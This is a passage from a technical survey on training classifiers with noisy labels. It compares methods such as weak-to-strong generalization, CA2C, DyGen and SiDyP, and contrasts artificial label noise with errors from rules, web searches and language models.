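A strong pretrained model can also learn from the labels of a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a simplified version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a strong model on a weak model's labels, then compared it with the weak model and with the same strong model trained on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

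(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and a strong model trained on correct labels is right 90 percent of the time, a student that is right 75 percent of the time has recovered half the gap. A student that copies every one of the weak model's labels recovers none of it.

GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

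The student can be more accurate than its labels because it learned much of what the task requires during pretraining. The labels mainly have to indicate which of its learned patterns is relevant, and even flawed labels can do that. Stronger students also agreed less often with the weak model's mistakes.

But a weak model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar inputs, so the student can learn them as a rule. Long training makes this worse. In the label-swap experiments, pretrained networks eventually fitted almost every wrong label. Encouraging confidence helps only if the student's confident predictions are mostly right. Otherwise it can reinforce the student's own mistakes.

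### The objection to prior knowledge

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CA2C*, argue that methods that need prior knowledge are poorly suited to real data. By prior knowledge they mean noise ratios, fixed thresholds, the share of examples to drop, and sets of clean examples. People with real noisy data usually have none of these.

This criticism applies to many of the methods above. Co-teaching and DyGen need an estimate of the noise ratio, and relabelling with generated images depends on its threshold. DivideMix raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 at 90 percent noise and uses a small validation set to choose the weight given to unlabelled images.

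CA2C trains two networks that supply each other's labels. One learns from the two most likely classes for each image, and the other learns which classes an image probably doesn't belong to. On CIFAR-100 with 80 percent symmetric noise, CA2C reached 41.0 percent accuracy and DivideMix reached 29.0 percent, both with the same seven-layer network. The DivideMix paper reported about twice that 29.0 percent with a larger network.

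On web photographs of aircraft, birds and cars, CA2C averaged 86.4 percent accuracy, compared with 80.4 percent for DivideMix and 85.8 percent for the best rival. These results show that a method can do well without being given a noise ratio, though CA2C's lead over the best rival is small. CA2C also has other settings, including the number of candidate classes, which Sheng and colleagues examined on CIFAR-100 at 20 percent noise.

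Sheng and colleagues' objection to prior knowledge evidently doesn't cover pretraining, since all their experiments on real data start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. A linear classifier on frozen features needs neither a known noise ratio nor clean labels. Zhu and colleagues chose its settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels alone.

Pretrained features must suit the task. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) tested DINOv2 features on ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 skin photographs with eight diagnoses. At 40 percent symmetric noise, a linear classifier's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 62.2 to 40.9 percent. On CIFAR-10, the same amount of noise lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on DINOv2 features by less than half a percentage point.

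Uneven class sizes probably contributed to the drop. The rarest diagnosis has only 239 photographs. At 40 percent symmetric noise, about 143 of them would keep their label, while about 1,430 photographs of other conditions would be given that diagnosis by mistake. Only 9 percent of the labels for that diagnosis would then be correct.

Selecting examples can recover some of the lost accuracy. Li and Wang adapted CUFIT, which first trains a linear classifier, then trains a larger one only on examples where the linear classifier agrees with the recorded label. This raised accuracy at 40 percent symmetric noise to 51.9 percent. They prefer agreement to small loss as a sign of a correct label, but in their comparison the examples with the smallest losses were more often correctly labelled. Under symmetric noise, 95 percent of the small-loss examples had correct labels, compared with 82 percent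 of those selected by agreement. Under asymmetric noise, the figures were 82 and 79 percent.

*Curriculum Fine-tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Medical Image Classification* (2024) introduced CUFIT. On another set of skin images, CUFIT's relative lead over a competing method grew from 0.85 percent at 10 percent label noise to 3.7 percent at 60 percent.

The best method still depended on the type of label noise. On ISIC2019 with 40 percent symmetric noise, early-learning regularisation, which keeps a classifier close to its earlier predictions, scored 55.6 percent and the adapted CUFIT 51.9 percent. With 40 percent asymmetric noise, CUFIT scored higher, at 56.7 percent compared with 53.3 percent. Choosing between them therefore requires some knowledge of the type of noise, even when the features come from a pretrained model.

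## Artificial noise compared with the errors of people, rules and language models

Most of the experiments so far used labels that researchers had corrupted on purpose, which let them set the noise ratio exactly. People, rules and language models usually get fewer labels wrong, but their errors follow patterns rarely found in artificial noise.

### How many labels are wrong in practice

Measuring a noise ratio requires both true and noisy labels, so exact figures exist mainly for datasets that researchers also labelled by hand. The figures below for labels from rules come from Zhuang and colleagues, and those for labels from language models come from Ye and colleagues. The figures for Hausa and Yorùbá, two African languages, come from *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022).

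| Dataset | Source of the labels | Classes | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumClaim (claims in financial reports) | Llama-3-70b | 2 | 4–8% |
| SemEval | Rules | 9 | 16% |
| ChemProt | Rules | 10 | 23% |
| 20newsgroup | Llama-3-70b | 20 | 24% |
| TREC (types of question) | Llama-3-70b | 6 | 30% |
| Yorùbá news titles | Keyword lists | 7 | 33% |
| TREC | Rules | 6 | 39% |
| CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N | Crowd workers | 10 and 100 | about 40% |
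| SemEval | Llama-3-70b | 9 | 49% |
| Hausa news titles | Keyword lists | 5 | 50% |
| SemEval | Mixtral-8x22b | 9 | 55–56% |
| Clothing1M and WebVision | Web pages | 14 and 1,000 | Not known exactly |

Only the labels for the Hausa titles and Mixtral's labels for the SemEval sentences are more than half wrong. The task matters as much as the labeller, since Llama-3-70b mislabelled less than a tenth of the financial sentences but almost half of the SemEval sentences. These language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

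*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes the noise levels of Clothing1M and WebVision as unknown, because nobody labelled their training images by hand. Published noise ratios for these two datasets are therefore estimates.

The ChemProt figure is doubtful too. Its labels come from 26 rules, one of which assigns the class "not" to any sentence containing that word. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a majority vote of the rules is right on only 55 percent of the test sentences, which would make the noise ratio 45 percent instead of 23. Sentences that no rule matches explain only part of the gap. The rules match about 86 percent of sentences, so even if every unmatched sentence counted as an error, at least 36 percent of the labels on matched sentences would be wrong. For TREC, the two papers report similar noise ratios of 37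 and 39 percent.

### Keyword errors at 50 percent noise

The Hausa training set contains 2,045 news titles in five topics, with labels that come from keyword lists. For example, a title that names an African country or capital gets the label "Africa". Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues trained a multilingual version of BERT on these labels and compared the results with results from artificial noise on AG News. They used noisy labels to decide when to stop training.

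| Dataset and noise | Clean labels | Noisy labels, early stopping | Noisy labels, no early stopping | Noisy labels, true T known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 70% symmetric | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% | 83.9% |
| AG News, 45%, all errors to one class | 94.4% | 88.9% | 64.7% | 92.9% |
| Yorùbá, 33% from keywords | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% | 66.0% |
| Hausa, 50% from keywords | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 46.6% |

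The AG News classifier lost 9 points of accuracy when 70 percent of its labels were wrong, while the Hausa classifier lost 37 points at a lower noise ratio. Dataset size probably explains part of the difference. AG News has 108,000 training articles, so it would still have about 32,000 correct labels at 70 percent noise, compared with about 1,000 for Hausa.

The kind of error also matters. For titles about Nigeria, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. The keyword lists also label many political titles "Nigeria", presumably because they name the country, and many other titles "World". Some topics are therefore past their breakdown point, although the average ratio is only 50 percent.

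Early stopping made no difference on Hausa. On AG News, the network learned the topics before it memorised the errors, so stopping in time almost doubled its accuracy at 70 percent noise. In Hausa, many titles share the keywords, so the network probably learned this pattern as easily as the topics. Its accuracy of 47 percent on Hausa is close to the share of correct labels in its training set.

The loss also separated correct from wrong labels much less well for both African languages than for AG News with 70 percent symmetric noise, where the separation was good. Co-teaching, which relies on small losses to identify correct labels, reached only 31.7 percent on Hausa, even though Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues gave it the true noise ratio.

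The last column of the table shows how much it helps to know the error rates. In theory, a learner that knows the transition matrix T can recover from heavy noise. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues had true labels for the training titles, so they could calculate T instead of estimating it. Using T added 4 points on AG News when all errors went to one class, but only about 1 point on Yorùbá and nothing on Hausa. A single matrix gives all political titles the same chance of each error, but the keyword lists mislabel those that contain certain words, so describing these errors would need a matrix for each title.

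Crowd workers' errors can be much less harmful at a similar noise ratio. The errors in CIFAR-10N are spread so thinly that Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues estimate at most 4 percent of the images are past their breakdown point.

### Photographs from web searches

Jiang and colleagues built datasets with a chosen ratio of real label errors, up to 80 percent. They started with Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of objects and animals, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models, and searched Google Images for more pictures of each class. Three to five workers judged whether each picture matched its class, giving about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 pictures. To add noise, they replaced some of the original images with web pictures that the workers had rejected, and kept the class label. They also made versions with symmetric noise at the same ratios.

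The table shows accuracy on Mini-ImageNet for networks trained from scratch. MentorMix, Jiang and colleagues' own method, gives more weight to examples with small losses and trains on blends of two images.

| Wrong labels | Symmetric, ordinary training | Symmetric, MentorMix | Web, ordinary training | Web, MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 75.1% | 70.9% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 63.0% | 73.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
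| 50% | 52.9% | 69.2% | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| 60% | 44.6% | 66.5% | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 25.9% | 59.9% | 48.8% | 50.2% |

(These are the best accuracies at any point in training, measured on clean images. Someone with only noisy labels would not know when to stop.)

At 80 percent noise, ordinary training was almost twice as accurate with web errors as with symmetric noise. The difference was larger on Stanford Cars even at 50 percent noise, where accuracy was 70.6 percent with web errors and 14.6 percent with symmetric noise.

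This doesn't mean that a classifier can cope with ordinary labelling errors in 80 percent of its examples, because the wrong web pictures mostly show things outside the list of classes (open-set noise). A search for ladybugs, for instance, also returned flies and other insects that belong to none of the 100 classes. Nearly every photograph in the web dataset that really shows a ladybug has the right label, whereas only one in five would under 80 percent symmetric noise. The true class therefore stays far from its breakdown point. The noise mainly harms the network by leaving it fewer good examples and teaching it to label some flies as ladybugs.

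Web errors were nevertheless harder to correct. At 80 percent noise, MentorMix added 34 points under symmetric noise but only 1.4 points with web labels. A fly mislabeled as a ladybug looks more like a ladybug than a random image from another class does, so its loss is less likely to reveal the error. Relabeling can't help either if the image's true class is not one of the dataset's classes.

Early stopping also mattered less with web labels. At 80 percent symmetric noise, accuracy fell from a peak of 25.9 percent to 14.0 percent at the end of training, but with web labels it fell only from 48.8 to 39.8 percent. On Stanford Cars with web labels, accuracy barely fell after its peak. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn the general pattern first when the errors come from the web.

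Pretraining on ImageNet removed the difference between the two kinds of noise. At 80 percent noise, the best accuracy was 76.1 percent with symmetric noise and 76.3 percent with web labels. However, the pretrained network had already learned Mini-ImageNet's classes from correct labels, because they all come from ImageNet, and few users would have a prior that matches their task so well.

### DyGen's smaller lead on real errors

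Zhuang and colleagues tested DyGen on both artificial and real errors. The strongest rival was a set of classifiers trained to agree and then corrected with NPC. DyGen beat it by an average of 3.10 points on artificial noise and 1.48 points on labels from rules, so artificial noise may make DyGen's advantage look about twice as large as it is.

But the noise ratios differed as well as the kinds of noise. The artificial noise had ratios of 20 and 40 percent, an average of 30, while the three rule-labelled datasets averaged 26 percent. With artificial noise, the average lead was 1.51 points at 20 percent and 4.69 points at 40 percent. The lead at 20 percent is almost the same as the lead on real errors, so the lower noise ratio could explain much of the difference. Zhuang and colleagues mention both the lower ratio and the more complicated mixture of errors.

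The three real datasets don't settle the matter, because the answer depends on which noise ratios one believes:

| Dataset | Wrong training labels, Zhuang and colleagues | Errors of the rules on test data, Zhu, Shen and colleagues | DyGen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 16% | 23% | 0.45 points |
| TREC | 39% | 37% | 1.37 points |
| ChemProt | 23% | 45% | 2.61 points |

DyGen's gain in the second column was largest on a dataset with moderate noise. Its lead in the third column grew steadily with the noise, as it did with artificial errors. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and they also differ in size and task.

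### Different errors at the same ratio

Ye and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they kept the sentences and the noise ratio almost constant and changed only the kind of error. They trained classifiers on SemEval with three kinds of artificial noise at 50 percent and with labels from Llama-3-70b, of which 49 percent were wrong. The last column compares DyGen with JoCoR, the best method they tested apart from DyGen and SiDyP.

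| Labels | Ordinary training | DyGen | DyGen's gain | SiDyP | DyGen's lead over JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 65.06% | 73.06% | 8.0 points | 74.26% | −0.4 points |
| Instance-dependent | 59.83% | 71.40% | 11.6 points | 73.19% | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3-70b, zero-shot | 51.59% | 60.86% | 9.3 points | 64.26% | 7.6 points |
| Asymmetric | 40.96% | 53.16% | 12.2 points | 59.63% | 8.2 points |

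The language model's errors harmed ordinary training more than symmetric or instance-dependent noise did, but less than asymmetric noise did. There is a possible explanation in the confusion matrices, which show how often each true class received each label.

Under symmetric noise, the correct label is eight times as frequent as any other, but under the asymmetric noise the correct and wrong labels are equally frequent. Llama-3-70b labelled some classes much more accurately than others, and when it was wrong, it tended to choose a related class.

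Suppose that five of nine equally common classes have 80 percent correct labels and the other four have 12.5 percent, with most examples of each of those four labeled as one related class. Half of all the labels are then wrong. A classifier that learned the most frequent label for each class would be right for five of the nine classes, or 56 percent of the time. It would be right every time under symmetric noise and about half the time under the asymmetric noise. The numbers are invented, but they put the accuracies under the three kinds of noise in the same order as in the experiment.

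DyGen improved on ordinary training by about as much with the language model's labels as with artificial noise. The differences between these gains are uncertain because DyGen's accuracy under asymmetric noise varied widely between runs. So at the same noise ratio, there is no sign that correction helps less just because the errors are real.

The comparison with JoCoR is more informative. JoCoR relies on small losses, which works well when wrong labels are scattered. But it fell almost as far behind DyGen on the Llama labels as it did under asymmetric noise, where many similar sentences have the same wrong label. Asymmetric noise was therefore the best imitation of Llama's errors for choosing a method. In the tests of Laya, a language model's disagreements with the test labels also tended to involve easily confused options.

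Ye and colleagues argue that language models' errors are harder to correct than artificial ones. They cite SiDyP's average lead over DyGen, which was 5.21 points on labels from language models and 3.26 points on the other kinds of noise. The second average includes labels from rules, which are not artificial, and the leads behind it range from 1.2 points under symmetric noise to 6.5 under asymmetric noise. The lead under asymmetric noise is larger than the average for language models, so whether artificial noise is easier to correct depends on the kind of artificial noise.

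The confusion matrices for Llama-3-70b, with and without worked examples in the prompt, also resembled the one for GPT-4. If the models fail on the same sentences as well, labels from several of them won't have the independent errors needed to identify T.

### When correction makes rule-made labels worse

Ye and colleagues repeated the SemEval test with labels from 164 rules, about 16 percent of which were wrong. NPC and DyGen both lowered the classifier's accuracy, although Zhuang and colleagues had found small gains on the same task:

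| Method | Zhuang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.4% | 84.1% |
| NPC | 72.2% | 81.2% |
| DyGen | 73.2% | 82.3% |
| SiDyP | | 85.9% |

The two columns use different test sets, of 692 and 600 sentences, so only the differences within a column are meaningful. These differences are small, and DyGen's loss of 1.8 points in the second column amounts to 11 sentences.

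Still, correction will probably do some harm here. At 16 percent noise, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about five to one, so a method has many more chances to spoil a label than to fix one. The errors also depend on the words the rules look for. One rule assigns the relation "Entity-Destination" when the word "into" links two things, as in "the boy walked into the room". It would give the same label to "she cut the cake into slices". The nearest neighbours of that sentence are likely to contain "into" as well, so a vote among them would keep the wrong label.

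Pretraining gives the language model some protection against the mistakes of such rules. Zhu, Shen and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on about 100 billion words, with versions pretrained on 1 million and 10 million words. The versions with little pretraining fitted the rules' labels faster than the true ones and struggled to become more accurate than the rules. Early in training, the full version was more accurate on the true labels than on the rules' labels, although it was trained only on the rules' labels. It later began to reproduce more of the rules' mistakes. Ordinary training with a well-pretrained model is therefore a strong baseline, which leaves less room for noise correction to improve accuracy.

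Zhuang and colleagues also used clean labels to select the best version of every method, while Ye and colleagues used noisy ones. A clean validation set can show when a correction has gone too far, but on a noisy one, a model that repeats the rules' mistakes may score well. This could explain why the gains turned into losses, although the papers also used different learning rates and nobody has isolated the cause.

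### What clean validation labels are worth

A method that needs clean labels to choose settings such as the learning rate and stopping time isn't learning from noisy labels alone. Zhu, Shen and colleagues studied this problem on eight English datasets whose labels came mostly from rules. They trained RoBERTa with five methods, from ordinary training to methods that reweight or correct the labels, and chose the settings in three ways.

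With clean validation labels, every method was more accurate than the rules that supplied its training labels. When the validation labels came from the same rules, the methods were barely more accurate than the rules, and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. About 30 clean examples per class usually gave most of the benefit.

Those clean examples could instead serve as training data. When Zhu, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the full clean validation sets and ignored the noisy labels, it beat all the specialised methods in almost every case. With smaller sets, the result depended on the number of clean examples:

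- With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best specialised methods, was more accurate than training on the clean examples.
- With 10 per class, training on the clean examples was already better on three of the four text classification datasets.
- For relations between things in a sentence, as in SemEval and ChemProt, training on clean examples often caught up at 10 to 20 per class.
- For finding names in text, it needed 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other. Even 400 sentences were only 0.3 percent of the noisy training set.

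This is a serious problem for the DyGen results. Zhuang and colleagues' clean validation sets contained about 22 examples per class for SemEval, 83 for TREC, 113 for 20newsgroup and 161 for ChemProt. A classifier trained on those examples alone might have matched DyGen, but their paper doesn't include that comparison. Their experiments show that DyGen uses noisy labels better than competing methods do, but not that the noisy labels were worth using.

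Other evidence suggests that noisy validation labels are not always so poor. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues found that choosing the stopping time with noisy labels instead of clean ones lowered accuracy by about half a point on AG News at 60 percent symmetric noise, and by one to two points on Hausa and Yorùbá. The two findings are compatible, because the Hausa and Yorùbá classifiers were about as accurate as the keyword labels they were trained on. Training therefore gained little, even though stopping with noisy labels lost little.

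Labels from language models are a clearer exception. Without clean validation labels, SiDyP reached 64 percent accuracy on SemEval, 17 points above Llama-3-70b itself, though it had a close estimate of the true error rate. Zhu, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a known noise ratio can help to choose settings without clean data, and they didn't test labels from language models.

The selection of SiDyP's settings was also far from ideal. Ye and colleagues list values that allow 69,120 combinations, but the SemEval validation set has only 178 sentences, about half of them mislabelled. If the errors were symmetric, a score on these labels would have a standard error equivalent to about 8 points of true accuracy. The final tests used clean labels, so poor selection would have lowered SiDyP's results, not inflated them. But checking the 178 sentences by hand would have given about 20 correct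 labels per class, roughly the number at which direct training caught up in the other study.

*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) is a later benchmark for labels from rules and similar sources. It counts noisy labels as useful only if a model trained on them, with or without further training on the clean examples, is significantly more accurate than one trained on the clean examples alone.

When clean labels are scarce, training on both noisy and clean labels is often best. Zhu, Shen and colleagues trained a model on the noisy labels first, then continued on the clean examples. Ordinary training followed by this second step did as well as or better than the specialised methods, even with five clean examples per class. The noisy labels helped less as the clean set grew. With 50 clean examples per class, or 500 clean sentences for finding names, they added less than one point on six of the eight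 datasets.

Accuracy also depends on which clean examples are used. It was highest when the rules had labeled about half of them correctly, and it fell substantially when the rules had labeled more than 70 percent correctly. The model can learn where the rules fail from clean examples that the rules mislabeled, but not from more labels produced by the same rules.
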